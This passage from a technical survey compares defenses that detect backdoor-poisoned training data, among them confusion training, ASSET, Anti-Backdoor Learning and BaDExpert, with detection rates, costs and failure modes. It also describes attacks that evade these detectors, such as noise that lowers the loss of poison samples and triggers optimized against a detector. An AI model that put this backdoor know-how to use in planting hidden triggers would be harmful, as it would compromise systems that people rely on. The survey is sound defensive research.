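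The method works only while poison is a minority of each class, and Zeng and colleagues trust it to select only about 5% of a dataset. For CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 images, just enough for CT's default clean set. They also tried two attacks that add noise to the poison samples to raise their weights, but neither got any poison into the 1,000 selected samples.

Qi and colleagues suggest using Meta-Sift to obtain the reserved clean set, but they did not run CT on a set obtained this way. Several other defenses worked about as well with sifted images as with images known to be clean. CT could be more sensitive to which clean images it uses, because Meta-Sift favors images that the network handles consistently. If the confusion batch contains only typical airplanes, for example, the model may still fit the unusual ones, and CT would then produce more false positives.

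### Which network to train

Whether confusion training works can depend on the choice of network. Qi and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10, tuning the settings separately for each. With ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, the method detected nearly all the poison samples from most attacks and kept the false positive rate below 5%. Results with VGG16 and DenseNet121 varied widely, and the method often failed.

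They attribute this to how easy the networks are to train. CT has only a few thousand steps to make a network unlearn one thing while retaining another. ResNet18 has skip connections, shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers and help the training signal reach the early layers. VGG16 has none, and DenseNet121 has many but is very deep. This explanation is based on the group's experience with these networks, not on an experiment that varied depth or shortcuts alone, so it is only a rough guide for networks other than the four.

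A network that works well for one detector may work poorly for another. Spectral Signatures, for instance, did far better against Adap-Blend with VGG-16 than with MobileNet-V2, while CT works better with MobileNet-V2. Running both CT and an older detector may therefore require training two networks.

The defender can screen the data with one network and train a different one for final use. Qi and colleagues trained a large model, ViT-B/16, on the screened ImageNet. It reached close to 81% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for a retrained ResNet18, and the trigger never worked.

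Screening with a small network works only if it learns the same backdoor that the large one would. The three attacks in the ImageNet test, a patch, a blended picture and a trigger called Trojan, are all easy to learn, and each used a poison rate of 1%. A trigger too subtle for the small network to learn could escape the screening and still work on the large one.

### What a run costs

Most of the computing time goes into the ordinary training at the start of each round. Because the dataset shrinks from round to round, the six rounds process 1 + 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/25 + 1/50 + 1/100 = 1.77 times as much data as a single training run. The confusion steps bring the total computing time to about twice that of a single run.

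Measured times match this estimate. On one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, CT took 150 minutes on CIFAR-10, and Spectral Signatures, which needs one ordinary training run and little else, took 77. On the smaller GTSRB, the times were 93 and 41 minutes. The ratio is higher on GTSRB, probably because CT takes 36,000 confusion steps regardless of dataset size. Pan and colleagues measured a larger ratio on CIFAR-10, with 6,300 seconds for CT and 1,863 for Spectral Signatures.

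A user can therefore expect the equivalent of two to three and a half ordinary training runs, plus one more to train the final model on the cleaned data. The computing time is a burden mainly on the large dataset, ImageNet. In their code's instructions, Qi and colleagues estimate 160 hours of computing to reproduce all their ImageNet results, and 3 hours for those on Ember, a collection of data about malicious and harmless programs. They ask for at least two Nvidia graphics cards. If the final model is large, confusion training with a small network takes little computation by comparison.

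### How much the settings matter

If the confusion factor λ is too low, the network keeps classifying clean images correctly, and CT wrongly flags them as poisoned. If λ is too high, the suspect batch hardly affects the training, and the network may lose the backdoor as well as its ability to classify clean images. At the default of 20, the suspect batch accounts for 5% of the weight in the training loss.

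Pan and colleagues object that CT depends heavily on tuning these weights and that its performance changes with the poison rate. Their results support the second claim better than the first. They reran CT with the original settings but only 1,000 clean images, and it found at least 95% of the poison from six of seven attacks. It found none from Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose trigger resembles real features of the target class. CT also failed when half of the dataset was poisoned, which they suggest may be because its settings were tuned on small poison rates. Neither they nor Qi and colleagues report an experiment that varies λ, so nobody has shown how far a user can change λ before CT fails.

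The published version of CT works out the labels of its clean samples itself and has been run with 250 images, so the criticism in *ASSET* that CT needs at least 2,000 labeled clean samples is out of date or mistaken.

Later users have tended to keep the original settings. *VDC* (2023), a paper on a detector that checks whether images match their labels, compares that detector with CT at the original λ = 20, 6,000 steps and six rounds. Keeping the same settings makes comparisons easier, but it means this later work offers little evidence on other values.

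A researcher can try several values of λ and keep the one that finds the most poison, but a defender can't tune this way without knowing which samples are poisoned. For a defender with no further information, the defaults with ResNet18 and 2,000 clean images are the best-tested starting point.

### How to recognize a failed run

The clearest sign that CT has failed is that it flags nearly every sample. A large network can memorize the label of every training image, even a wrong one. If the wrong labels in the confusion batch stayed the same throughout training, the network could memorize both them and the labels of the suspect data. It would then predict the given label of every suspect sample, and CT would flag them all as poison. Drawing new labels for the confusion batch at every step prevents this, because the network cannot memorize labels that keep changing.

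A milder form of the problem can remain, and the class test at the end may conceal it. One can check for it before that test by computing, for each class, the share of samples whose label the inference model predicts. Random guessing among ten classes would give 10%. A successful run should give less for clean classes, because the network has learned to avoid the right answer. A much higher share in many classes suggests that the network still classifies clean images correctly. A much higher share in only one class may instead mean that the class contains many poison samples.

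A run can also fail silently. Pan and colleagues applied CT to data for fine-tuning, which is further training of a network that has already learned from other images. In one case they updated only the network's last layer and poisoned a fifth of the data with a blended trigger, and CT flagged nothing. A user who did not know about the poison could easily have concluded that the data was clean. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, the default setup flagged about 1,100 images on average, so an empty list from that setup on CIFAR-10 is a reason to check the run.

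Results also vary with the random seed, which determines the order of the batches and the choice of wrong labels. Qi and colleagues warn about this in their code's instructions. With the patch attack on CIFAR-10, the FPR averaged 1.0% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points over three runs, so one run might flag 100 clean images and another 900. With 250 clean images, the TPR for Adap-Patch varied by about five points around its average of 84%. Two or three runs with different seeds show whether the same classes and samples are flagged each time. Samples flagged in every run are better candidates for inspection, though an unusual clean image could also be flagged repeatedly.

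None of these signs shows how much poison CT has missed. The user can check by planting some, a test suggested here and not taken from the CT papers. The user stamps their own trigger on about 100 images in a copy of the suspect data, relabels those images as one class, and runs CT on the copy. The planted images must stay out of the reserved clean set. The user can confirm that the planted backdoor works by testing it on the model produced by the ordinary training at the start of the run. If the backdoor works but CT misses most of the planted samples, the run has failed, regardless of what else it flagged.

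All five older detectors caught the plain patch trigger on CIFAR-10, so catching it is weak evidence that a detector works. A faint trigger with cover samples, as in Adap-Blend, is a harder test. Samples with the same trigger tend to be caught or missed together, so repeating the run with several triggers and seeds is more informative than planting more samples with the same trigger.

The user can also use planted samples to tune λ, but the resulting settings may suit the planted trigger better than the attacker's. Planted samples take up places in the later rounds that real poison samples could fill. The last round on CIFAR-10 holds only 500 samples, so the planted set should stay small, and a final run without it is a sensible precaution.

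## Other detectors that change training to expose poison

CT makes clean samples impossible to fit, so the poison samples are the ones with a low loss. Another detector, ASSET, changes training so that the poison samples end up with a high loss instead. Pan and colleagues at Virginia Tech, Northeastern University and Sony AI presented it at the same 2023 USENIX Security Symposium as CT.

### How ASSET raises the loss of poison

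ASSET trains a network by alternating between two steps. One lowers a loss on a batch from a small set of trusted images, and the other raises that loss on a batch from the suspect data. Airplanes in the suspect data look like airplanes in the trusted set, so the two steps roughly cancel for them. No trusted image contains the attacker's square, so nothing cancels the increase in loss for a dog image that has it.

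In one formula, with f(x, θ) as the network's output for an image, ASSET looks for

θ* = argmin over θ of [average of L_min(f(x, θ)) over trusted x − average of L_max(f(x, θ)) over suspect x]

For L_min, Pan and colleagues use the variance of the network's class scores. If fᵢ is the score for class i, f̄ the average score and k the number of classes, then

L_var = (1/k) · Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²

This loss is zero when the network scores all classes equally, and it needs no labels. For unlabeled suspect data, L_max is the same variance, so clean samples end up with nearly flat scores and poison samples with uneven ones. For labeled data, ASSET uses cross-entropy as L_max, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the sample's label. Cross-entropy separates the two groups faster than variance does. A clean sample with flat scores over ten classes has a cross-entropy of ln 10,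 about 2.3, and poison samples should lie well above that.

Pan and colleagues support the approach with Le Cam's bound from statistics. The lowest error any detector can reach in telling distributions P and Q apart is ½ · (1 − TV(P, Q)), where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the distributions have no images in common. Images with a trigger practically never occur in clean data, so a perfect detector exists. But the bound doesn't provide a way to find it, and nobody has proved that ASSET's alternating steps do, so the evidence for ASSET is experimental.

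### The inner step for rare and slow poison

The plain version fails when poison is rare. With 150 poison samples among 50,000, most suspect batches contain none, so raising the average loss of a batch mostly affects clean samples. It also fails when the network takes many epochs to learn the backdoor. By then, a large network can memorize which kind of batch each image appeared in, and it gives every suspect sample a high loss.

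Both problems would disappear if the loss-raising step used only poison. ASSET approximates this by picking out the most suspicious samples in each suspect batch:

1. Before the main procedure starts, train a network on the suspect data in the ordinary way, backdoor included.
2. For each pair of batches, run the images through this network and train a very small second network on its outputs. The target is 0 for trusted images and 1 for suspect ones.
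3. Keep the suspect samples that the small network most confidently marks as 1, and raise the loss on those alone.

The small network gets contradictory targets for clean images, because similar images appear in both batches. Ideally, it would give them a value of about one half. Poison appears only among the suspect samples, so its value can approach 1. The network has only two layers and 128 hidden units, which keeps it from memorizing the batches.

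The number of poison samples differs from batch to batch, so ASSET cannot keep a fixed number of samples from each. It converts the small network's results to a score called adjusted outlyingness, which measures how far a value lies from the bulk of a skewed distribution, and keeps samples that score 2 or more. This step can miss some poison, as long as most of the samples it keeps are poison.

To set a final threshold that catches as much poison as possible, ASSET first sets aside the half of the samples with the highest loss, which should include all the poison if the attacker controls less than half of the data. It then fits a bell curve to the losses of the remaining samples and flags every sample at which the curve's density is below 10⁻⁶, or about five standard deviations from the center if the standard deviation is 1. ASSET uses a single curve because fitting two, one for clean samples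 and one for poison, tends to split the clean samples in two when poison is rare.

Against a patch attack with 5% poison on CIFAR-10, the inner step raised the TPR from 39% to 99.5%. The plain version's FPR was 37%. At 20% poison, the plain version had a TPR of 96.6%.

### What ASSET found

Pan and colleagues tested detectors in 56 attack settings across three ways of training a model. In ordinary supervised training, the model learns from scratch on labeled data. In self-supervised learning, a network first learns from unlabeled images, for example by learning to represent two altered copies of the same image similarly, and the user then trains only a last layer on labeled data. The poison is among the unlabeled images. In transfer learning, the user fine-tunes all of an existing network, or only its last layer, on poisoned data.

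The table gives ASSET's main results on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 trusted images. CL, Sleeper Agent, the hidden-trigger attack and Narcissus are all clean-label attacks. CTRL hides its trigger in the frequencies of an image.

| Training | Attack and poison rate | TPR | FPR | ASR without defense | ASR after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | BadNet, 5% | 99.5% | 0.6% | 96.5% | 2.7% |
| Supervised | Blend, 5% | 100% | 0% | 94.9% | 0.4% |
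| Supervised | WaNet, 10% | 90.7% | 8.1% | 99.4% | 1.9% |
| Supervised | ISSBA, 1% | 95.6% | 0.4% | 92.6% | 1.6% |
| Supervised | CL, 1% | 96.2% | 0.8% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Supervised | Sleeper Agent, 1% | 96.6% | 0.4% | 76.7% | 1.1% |
| Supervised | Narcissus, 0.05% | 92.0% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 9.7% |
| Self-supervised | CTRL, 1% | 97.4% | 0.7% | 81.4% | 2.5% |
| Transfer, all layers | BadNet, 20% | 98.7% | 1.0% | 97.5% | 10.2% |
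| Transfer, all layers | Sleeper Agent, 5% | 95.2% | 0.5% | 98.7% | 8.4% |
| Transfer, last layer | Blend, 20% | 99.2% | 0.1% | 93.9% | 16.2% |
| Transfer, last layer | Hidden trigger, 5% | 95.6% | 0.3% | 56.4% | 3.4% |

ASSET's most striking result is on Narcissus, an attack that uses only 25 poison samples. ASSET found 23 of them, while none of the seven other detectors in the comparison found more than 12%. ASSET also flagged about 170 clean images, so roughly one in eight of the images it flagged was poisoned.

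ASSET's performance depends little on the poison rate. Pan and colleagues planted between 25 and 25,000 poison samples with a patch or a blended trigger, and ASSET missed at most 17. Against four simultaneous attacks, each aimed at a different class, it found between 87% and 100% of each attack's poison, with an FPR of 0.4%.

In self-supervised learning, ASSET found 95% of the poison on average over three attacks, while Beatrix, the best of the older detectors, found 26%. Beatrix looks for unusual correlations among a network's activations. ASSET remained effective with four self-supervised methods. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it found 89% to 99% of the poison. It also found all the poison in a small test on movie reviews, 10% of which contained a string of nonsense words as the trigger.

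Two of ASSET's published figures should be read with caution. The abstract gives a lead of 33.2 percentage points over the best existing method in transfer learning, but the lead in the CIFAR-10 results is 26.8 points, with an average TPR of 97.2% against 70.4% for SPECTRE. On STL-10, ASSET's lead over CT was under three points. The FPR for the 5% patch attack is 0.55% in the main comparison but 5.24% in the test of the inner step, a difference of more than 2,000 wrongly flagged clean images.

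The experiments also leave out TaCT, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, the attacks that most reduced the older detectors' performance. The developers ran all of these tests themselves, and Yang and colleagues did not include ASSET among the eight detectors they compared with SCR.

ASSET needs few trusted images, but they have to be clean. With ten, one per class, it found 98% of the patch poison. With one poison sample among 1,000 trusted images, its TPR fell from 99.5% to 85%, and with five it fell to 79%.

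An attacker who knows the defender's networks and trusted images can add noise to each poison sample that lowers its loss under ASSET. This cut the TPR to 61% for the patch, 41% for CL and 36% for Narcissus. The noise also weakened the triggers, and only the patch still worked more than half the time after cleaning. When the attacker prepared the noise with a different network from the defender's, ASSET found at least 83% of the poison from every attack, although for Sleeper Agent it also flagged 47% of the clean images.

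### How the signals of CT and ASSET differ

CT and ASSET both use trusted images to control how a network treats clean data, and both flag the samples on which this control fails. CT flags the samples that the network still fits, while ASSET flags those with a high loss.

CT must compare the network's prediction with each sample's given label, so it cannot screen unlabeled data. ASSET can, because it uses the variance of the class scores, which does not depend on a label.

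CT also works only if the backdoor survives the confusion steps. CT misses Narcissus, whose trigger imitates real features, because scrambling those features also breaks the backdoor. ASSET only needs poison samples to differ from trusted images in some way the network can detect. In the self-supervised tests, it detected 92% and 96% of the poison from two attacks that hardly worked (ASR below 10%).

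Like CT, ASSET can wrongly flag clean images that resemble nothing in the trusted set. If both detectors use the same trusted set, they may wrongly flag the same unusual clean images, so running both is a weaker check than it seems.

ASSET is faster than CT. On the same graphics card, ASSET took 3,600 seconds and CT took 6,300. Half of ASSET's time went to the ordinary training run.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning and the speed of learning

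An earlier method changes training without any trusted data. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss of clean and poison samples. The loss always fell faster on the poison samples, and for six attacks their loss was close to zero after two epochs. A trigger rule such as "square means airplane" is much simpler than the features airplanes have in common, which a network needs many epochs to learn.

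Flagging the samples with the lowest loss after a few epochs does not work well, however. Some poison samples still have a high loss at that point, and if training goes on beyond about 20 epochs, many clean samples have a low one. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) therefore holds the clean samples back. For the first 20 epochs, it replaces each sample's loss ℓ with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where γ is 0.5. While ℓ is above γ, training lowers it as usual. Once it drops below γ, the sign flips and training pushes it up again. The loss of clean samples hovers around the threshold, while that of poison samples falls so fast that it breaks through.

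ABL then isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 epochs, it trains normally on the other 99% and raises the loss on the isolated samples, so that the network unlearns the link between the trigger and the label. This also counters the poison that ABL failed to isolate, because those samples carry the same trigger. When half of the dataset was poisoned with a patch, isolating 1% of the dataset reduced the ASR from 100% to 5%.

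Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. The defense was weaker against Blend, which kept an ASR between 16% and 25% on the three datasets. Li and colleagues suspect that a faintly blended picture resembles patterns that also occur in clean images.

ABL produces a repaired model and only a partial list of poison samples. It isolates a fixed 1% of the training set, which suits heavy poisoning better than light poisoning. In a CIFAR-10 set with 150 poison samples, at least 350 of the 500 isolated images would be clean.

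ABL's main weakness is poison that the network learns slowly. Li and colleagues observed that the loss falls faster for stronger attacks and higher poison rates, and that it fell somewhat more slowly for two of their nine attacks. Pan and colleagues later used ABL as a detector by flagging the samples with the lowest loss. It found 85% of the patch poison, 28% of the WaNet poison and none of the Narcissus poison, which did not have the lowest loss early in training.

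Xu, Yang and colleagues ran ABL on CIFAR-10 with 5% poison as a baseline for their own defense in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025). ABL reduced the ASR to 1% for a patch and 4% for Blend, but left it at 81% for WaNet and nearly 100% for BPP, an attack that slightly reduces the number of colors in an image. It had no effect on two clean-image attacks, which change only labels. The average ASR over eleven attacks was 44%, compared with the 7.7% that Li and colleagues had measured with twice as much poison and an easier set of attacks.

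CT also looks for low loss, but it does not require the model to learn poison samples faster than clean ones. The model completes a full ordinary training run before the confusion steps, which gives it time to learn poison that it learns slowly.

### Strengthening the backdoor for older detectors

The detectors of the post-hoc kind can also benefit from a change in training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, keep the detectors and replace the training procedure with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method originally meant to make models more accurate on new data. SAM solves

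min over θ of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε)

It searches for parameters at which the loss stays low even after the worst shift ε of size at most ρ. These tests used ρ = 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues chose SAM because of its effect on individual neurons. They measured how much each neuron's activation changes when the trigger is added to an image. Compared with ordinary training, SAM increased this change in the neurons that react most to the trigger and sometimes reduced it in the others. They also found a correlation of 0.71 between the size of the largest changes in a network and how well detectors separated its poison, which means the
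 size of these changes accounts for about half of the variation in detection.

SAM also spreads out the clean samples within each class, which can hide the poison again. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescale the representations so that directions in which clean samples vary a lot count for less, much as SPECTRE does. They estimate this variation partly from 250 trusted images per class.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 and 5% poison. The first two columns give the TPR for Adap-Blend, and the last gives the average gain over ten attacks.

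| Detector | Adap-Blend, ordinary training | Adap-Blend, with SAM | Average gain in TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE | 24.1% | 65.9% | 29.8 points |
| SCAn | 92.5% | 97.3% | 3.2 points |
| Spectral Signatures | 20.2% | 91.0% | 24.2 points |
| Activation Clustering | 1.5% | 97.1% | 29.2 points |
| Beatrix | 6.2% | 99.9% | 85.5 points |

*Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection* reports an average gain of 34 points, but half of that comes from Beatrix, and the average without it is about 22. Before SAM, Beatrix found 57% of the patch poison and 5% of the Blend poison, whereas Pan and colleagues had measured 94% and 68% with the same dataset, network and poison rate. Part of Beatrix's gain may therefore come from a poor baseline.

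SAM does not always help. With SAM, Activation Clustering found slightly less of the patch poison, and its FPR rose from 0.1% to 13%. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the average TPR stayed below 60% even with SAM, although the attacks were also weak at that rate, with an average ASR of 32%. These results give little assurance that the detectors would catch 50 well-chosen poison samples.

### CSC and decoy shortcuts

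Two methods from 2026 again use the observation that networks learn backdoors early. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *CSC* that poison samples form isolated clusters in the latent representations from the first epochs of ordinary training. Their method, Cluster Segregation Concealment, groups the samples by these representations with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points without needing the number of groups in advance. It then identifies abnormal clusters by their density and mix of classes.

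CSC assigns the samples it flags to an extra, virtual class and fine-tunes the last part of the network on the new labels, instead of deleting the samples or raising their loss. The network then assigns inputs with the trigger to this meaningless class, and it doesn't lose accuracy through unlearning. In tests with twelve attacks on four datasets, CSC brought the average ASR close to zero with little loss of accuracy, and did better than nine other defenses. It still relies on latent separability, though at an earlier stage of training, so it is most likely to miss poison that the network learns slowly.

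In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce Trapping and Removing (TR), which gives the backdoor an easier place to form by adding a short side branch from the input straight to the final classifier. For ResNet18, the branch has three convolution blocks. When they trained such a branch together with a main network under five attacks, the branch had the higher ASR in the early epochs and the main network had the higher clean accuracy. This is because a few layers are enough to detect a simple trigger, such as a square, but not to tell apart classes such as dogs and cats.

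During training, TR combines the predictions of the two branches, and it gives the main network the weight

w_main = E_main / (E_main + E_side)

where E is the entropy of a branch's prediction, which is low when the branch is confident. If the side branch is already confident about a sample, the main network gets more weight. This lets the main network learn the clean samples that the side branch picked up early on, but it also exposes it to poison. TR therefore adds loss terms that push the representations and predictions of the two branches apart. Others keep each branch away from what the other had learned by the previous epoch. After training, the user throws the side branch away, and the backdoor should go with it.

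TR needs no trusted data. Zhu and colleagues tested it with ten attacks, four datasets and five network architectures, and report that it outperformed ten other defenses. They acknowledge that the side branch has difficulty learning a complex trigger early, in which case the main network may also start to learn it. The extra loss terms are meant to prevent this. For someone screening a dataset, the main drawback is that TR produces a model rather than a list of suspect files.

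Honeypot modules for language models use a similar idea, but there the attacker usually poisons the data used to fine-tune a pretrained network. Zhu and colleagues consider training from scratch the harder case, because in their plots the poison forms a separate cluster in a pretrained network but mixes with clean samples in one trained from scratch. Pan and colleagues saw the opposite in their plots. Both groups used t-SNE, which projects high-dimensional points onto two dimensions and distorts the distances between them. Detection rates don't resolve the disagreement either. From supervised to transfer learning, the average TPR of Spectral Signatures fell from 52% to 47%, while SPECTRE's rose from 68% to 70%, and the attacks differed between the two settings.

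### BaDExpert: the same trick on a finished model

*BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023), also from the Princeton group, applies the idea behind CT to models whose training data is not available. It fine-tunes a copy of the finished model on a small set of clean images with wrong labels. The copy loses its ability to classify ordinary images but keeps the backdoor, so Xie and colleagues call it a backdoor expert. CT needs batches of suspect data to preserve the backdoor during this training, whereas BaDExpert has no such data and relies on very small training steps.

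A second copy, fine-tuned on the same images with correct labels, keeps its ordinary abilities and loses part of the backdoor. When an input x arrives, the original model makes a prediction y, and BaDExpert computes

score = (confidence of the second copy in y) / (confidence of the backdoor expert in y)

A low score means that the expert agrees with the prediction and the repaired copy does not. BaDExpert rejects such inputs.

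Xie and colleagues measured BaDExpert's performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random input with the trigger as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. With 2,000 clean images, BaDExpert averaged 99.0% over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, while the best of the four other detectors averaged 83.5%. BaDExpert reduced the average ASR from 97% to 5% and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. With 200 clean images, its AUROC against the Blend attack fell to about 90%.

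The AUROC stayed between 97.5% and 99.6% for TaCT, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, even though these attacks tie the backdoor to the ordinary content of the image. This suggests that enough of the backdoor survives for detection when a model forgets that content, which is also relevant to CT. However, the second copy contributes to these figures, and CT has no equivalent. The lowest result, 87.0%, came from an attack in which Xie and colleagues optimized the trigger to avoid activating the expert.

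BaDExpert screens inputs while a model is in use, so it complements dataset cleaning. Unlike CT, it also works against backdoors planted by editing a model's weights.

### The methods compared

| Method | Change in training | Needs | Signal | Known or likely weak points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | Adds trusted images with random wrong labels | Trusted images, labeled suspect data | Samples the network still fits | Narcissus; very high poison rates |
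| ASSET | Lowers a loss on trusted images, raises it on suspect ones | Trusted images; no labels | High loss | Poisoned or unrelated trusted images; an attacker who knows the networks |
| ABL | Holds each sample's loss near 0.5 | Labeled suspect data only | Lowest loss after 20 epochs | Narcissus, WaNet, BPP, clean-image attacks |
| SAM with an older detector | Makes the loss robust to small parameter shifts | Trusted images | Latent representations | Poison rates around 0.1% |
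| CSC | Moves flagged samples to a virtual class | Labeled suspect data | Abnormal clusters in early epochs | Probably slow-learning poison |
| TR | Adds a side branch, later removed | Labeled suspect data only | None; gives no list of poison samples | Probably complex triggers |
| BaDExpert | Fine-tunes a finished model on wrong labels | The model and trusted images | Agreement between the model and the expert | Triggers optimized against the expert; does not screen training data |

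## How well confusion training finds poison

Qi and colleagues, who developed CT, published its first full test in 2023. They used ResNet18 and 2,000 reserved clean images to test CT against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB. They left out two attacks on GTSRB because the attacks' creators had released poison samples or models only for CIFAR-10. They ran every experiment three times, and after each run they trained a new ResNet18 from scratch on the images that CT had not flagged. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) state in *USENIX’23 Artifact Appendix* that their released code can reproduce the main figures.

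The table gives the averages, with the ASR measured on the retrained model. Trojan uses a fixed pattern, SIG is a clean-label attack that overlays a faint wave pattern, and Dynamic generates a different trigger for each image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 TPR | CIFAR-10 FPR | CIFAR-10 ASR | GTSRB TPR | GTSRB FPR | GTSRB ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.2% | – | – | 3.3% | – |
| BadNet | 100% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 100% | 0% | 0.2% |
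| Blend | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 100% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Trojan | 100% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| CL | 100% | 0.7% | 0.9% | – | – | – |
| SIG | 100% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Dynamic | 99.8% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 99.2% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| ISSBA | 100% | 0.7% | 0.6% | – | – | – |
| WaNet | 96.5% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| TaCT | 100% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 98.5% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
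| Adap-Patch | 96.0% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 94.2% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Adap-Blend | 96.2% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 98.3% | 1.6% | 0.3% |

Confusion training found at least 94% of the poison in all 20 cases. After retraining, the attacks succeeded on at most 4% of inputs with the trigger, compared with 53% to 100% without a defense. Cleaning the poisoned datasets lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

None of the other 14 defenses in the comparison did this consistently. Each left an ASR above 20% at least once.

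CT also worked on data other than images. The malware dataset Ember has 600,000 labeled training samples, each a list of 2,351 numbers that describe one Windows program. Qi and colleagues poisoned 1% of the samples in two ways. In the first attack, the attacker could change any of the numbers, and in the second, only those that correspond to editable parts of a program file. With 5,000 clean samples, CT found 99.9% of the poison in the first attack and 99.8% in the second, at an FPR of 3%. The ASR fell from 84% in the first and 62% in the second to zero in both.

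Ember is an unusual test for CT because it has only two classes. The wrong label for a harmless program is always "malicious", so the labels in the confusion batch cannot vary from step to step as they do for images. Evidently, CT does not always need that variation.

On ImageNet, again with 1% poison, confusion training found 99.5% of the patch poison and all of the Blend and Trojan poison, rounded to a tenth of a percent. It wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean samples. The retrained ResNet18 had an attack success rate of at most 0.1% and was as accurate as one trained on the original data. The trigger also failed on the larger ViT-B/16 that Qi and colleagues trained on the cleaned data.

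### How many of the flags are correct

A low FPR still means many wrong flags when poison is rare. For Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10, only about one flag in 13 was correct.

The next table gives the approximate counts for this and other cases, calculated from the published rates.

| Dataset and attack | Poison samples | Poison flagged | Clean samples flagged | Share of flags that are poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
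| CIFAR-10, none | 0 | 0 | 1,100 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 150 | 150 | 500 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, TaCT | 150 | 150 | 750 | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | 150 | 144 | 1,400 | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | 150 | 144 | 1,745 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10, ISSBA | 1,000 | 1,000 | 340 | 74% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 2,500 | 2,410 | 140 | 94% |
| GTSRB, Adap-Patch | 118 | 111 | 1,020 | 10% |
| Ember, either attack | 6,000 | 5,990 | 17,800 | 25% |
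| ImageNet, BadNet | 13,000 | 12,900 | 1,300 | 91% |

The shares are lowest in the cases where the poison is hardest to recognize by eye, since Adap-Blend spreads faint fragments of a picture over each image.

CT can flag more samples in a clean dataset than in a poisoned one. It flagged about 1,100 images in unpoisoned CIFAR-10 but about 650 in the version with 150 patch samples. This is probably because CT's later rounds keep the samples with the lowest loss, which are ordinary images when there is no poison.

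The wrong flags may also come from only a few classes, but the published figures do not break them down by class. The 1,745 clean images flagged in the Adap-Blend case are 3.5% of CIFAR-10, but would be 35% of a single class if they all came from it. On unpoisoned GTSRB, CT flagged nearly 1,300 images, more than the dataset's 43 classes contain on average (about 900).

On Ember, CT removed nearly 18,000 clean files, and accuracy fell from about 99.1% to 98.8%. The drop is small, but the share of misclassified files rose by a third, from about 0.9% to 1.2%, which matters for a malware filter that checks millions of files.

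### What the ImageNet figures leave open

Qi and colleagues suspect that CT's low FPR on ImageNet comes from the dataset's size and variety, which make clean samples harder to memorize.

Another possible explanation is that the detector identifies the target class and discards everything in it. At a poison rate of 1%, the attacker adds about 13,000 images to that class, ten for every clean one. Discarding the whole class would remove all the poison, for a TPR of 100%. It would also remove the class's 1,300 or so clean images, which make up a thousandth of ImageNet, for an FPR of 0.1%. A detector could reach these rates without distinguishing poison samples from clean ones within the class.

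Overall accuracy would hardly show the loss. A model trained without one of the 1,000 classes would lose at most 0.1 percentage points of test accuracy, about as much as accuracy varied between runs. The low ASR would not show the loss either, because a model trained without examples of the target class would not learn to predict that class.

CT also flagged 0.1% of the images in unpoisoned ImageNet. This supports the developers' explanation if those images came from many classes, but supports the alternative if they made up most of one class.

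After CT had screened the data with the Trojan attack, the retrained ResNet18 still assigned 0.1% of the images with the trigger to the target class. This is slight evidence against a complete loss of that class, because it suggests that the training data probably still included some examples of it. But a few missed poison samples could have had the same effect, since the reported TPR of 100% is rounded. The published results do not show which of the two explanations is correct. The retrained model's accuracy on the target class alone would largely settle the question.

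A later experiment on CIFAR-100 shows that CT can separate poison from clean samples when poison dominates a class. Yang and colleagues used ISSBA to add 2,500 poison samples to a class with about 500 clean ones. CT found 88% of the poison and flagged almost no clean images.

### From 25 poison samples to 25,000

Qi and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with poison rates from 0.1% to 10%, or 50 to 5,000 poison samples. They stopped at 5% for the two clean-label attacks, because a 10% rate would have poisoned the entire target class. They started at 1% for ISSBA and 2% for WaNet, because those backdoors didn't work at lower rates.

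CT's TPR stayed close to 100% for most attacks and poison rates. It fell somewhat at a 0.1% poison rate for SIG, Dynamic, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, and at high poison rates for Adap-Patch. In these cases, CT still did about as well as SPECTRE and SCAn or better.

Pan and colleagues tested a wider range in their work on ASSET, with 1,000 clean images. They counted the poison samples that CT missed:

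| Poison samples in CIFAR-10 | Missed, BadNet | Missed, Blend |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 2 |
| 500 | 0 | 16 |
| 2,500 | 20 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 3,659 |
| 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

CT found 24 of 25 patch samples and 23 of 25 blended ones, which is better than the drops that Qi and colleagues saw with rare poison might suggest. However, this test includes only the older attacks, and the drops at 0.1% were for other attacks.

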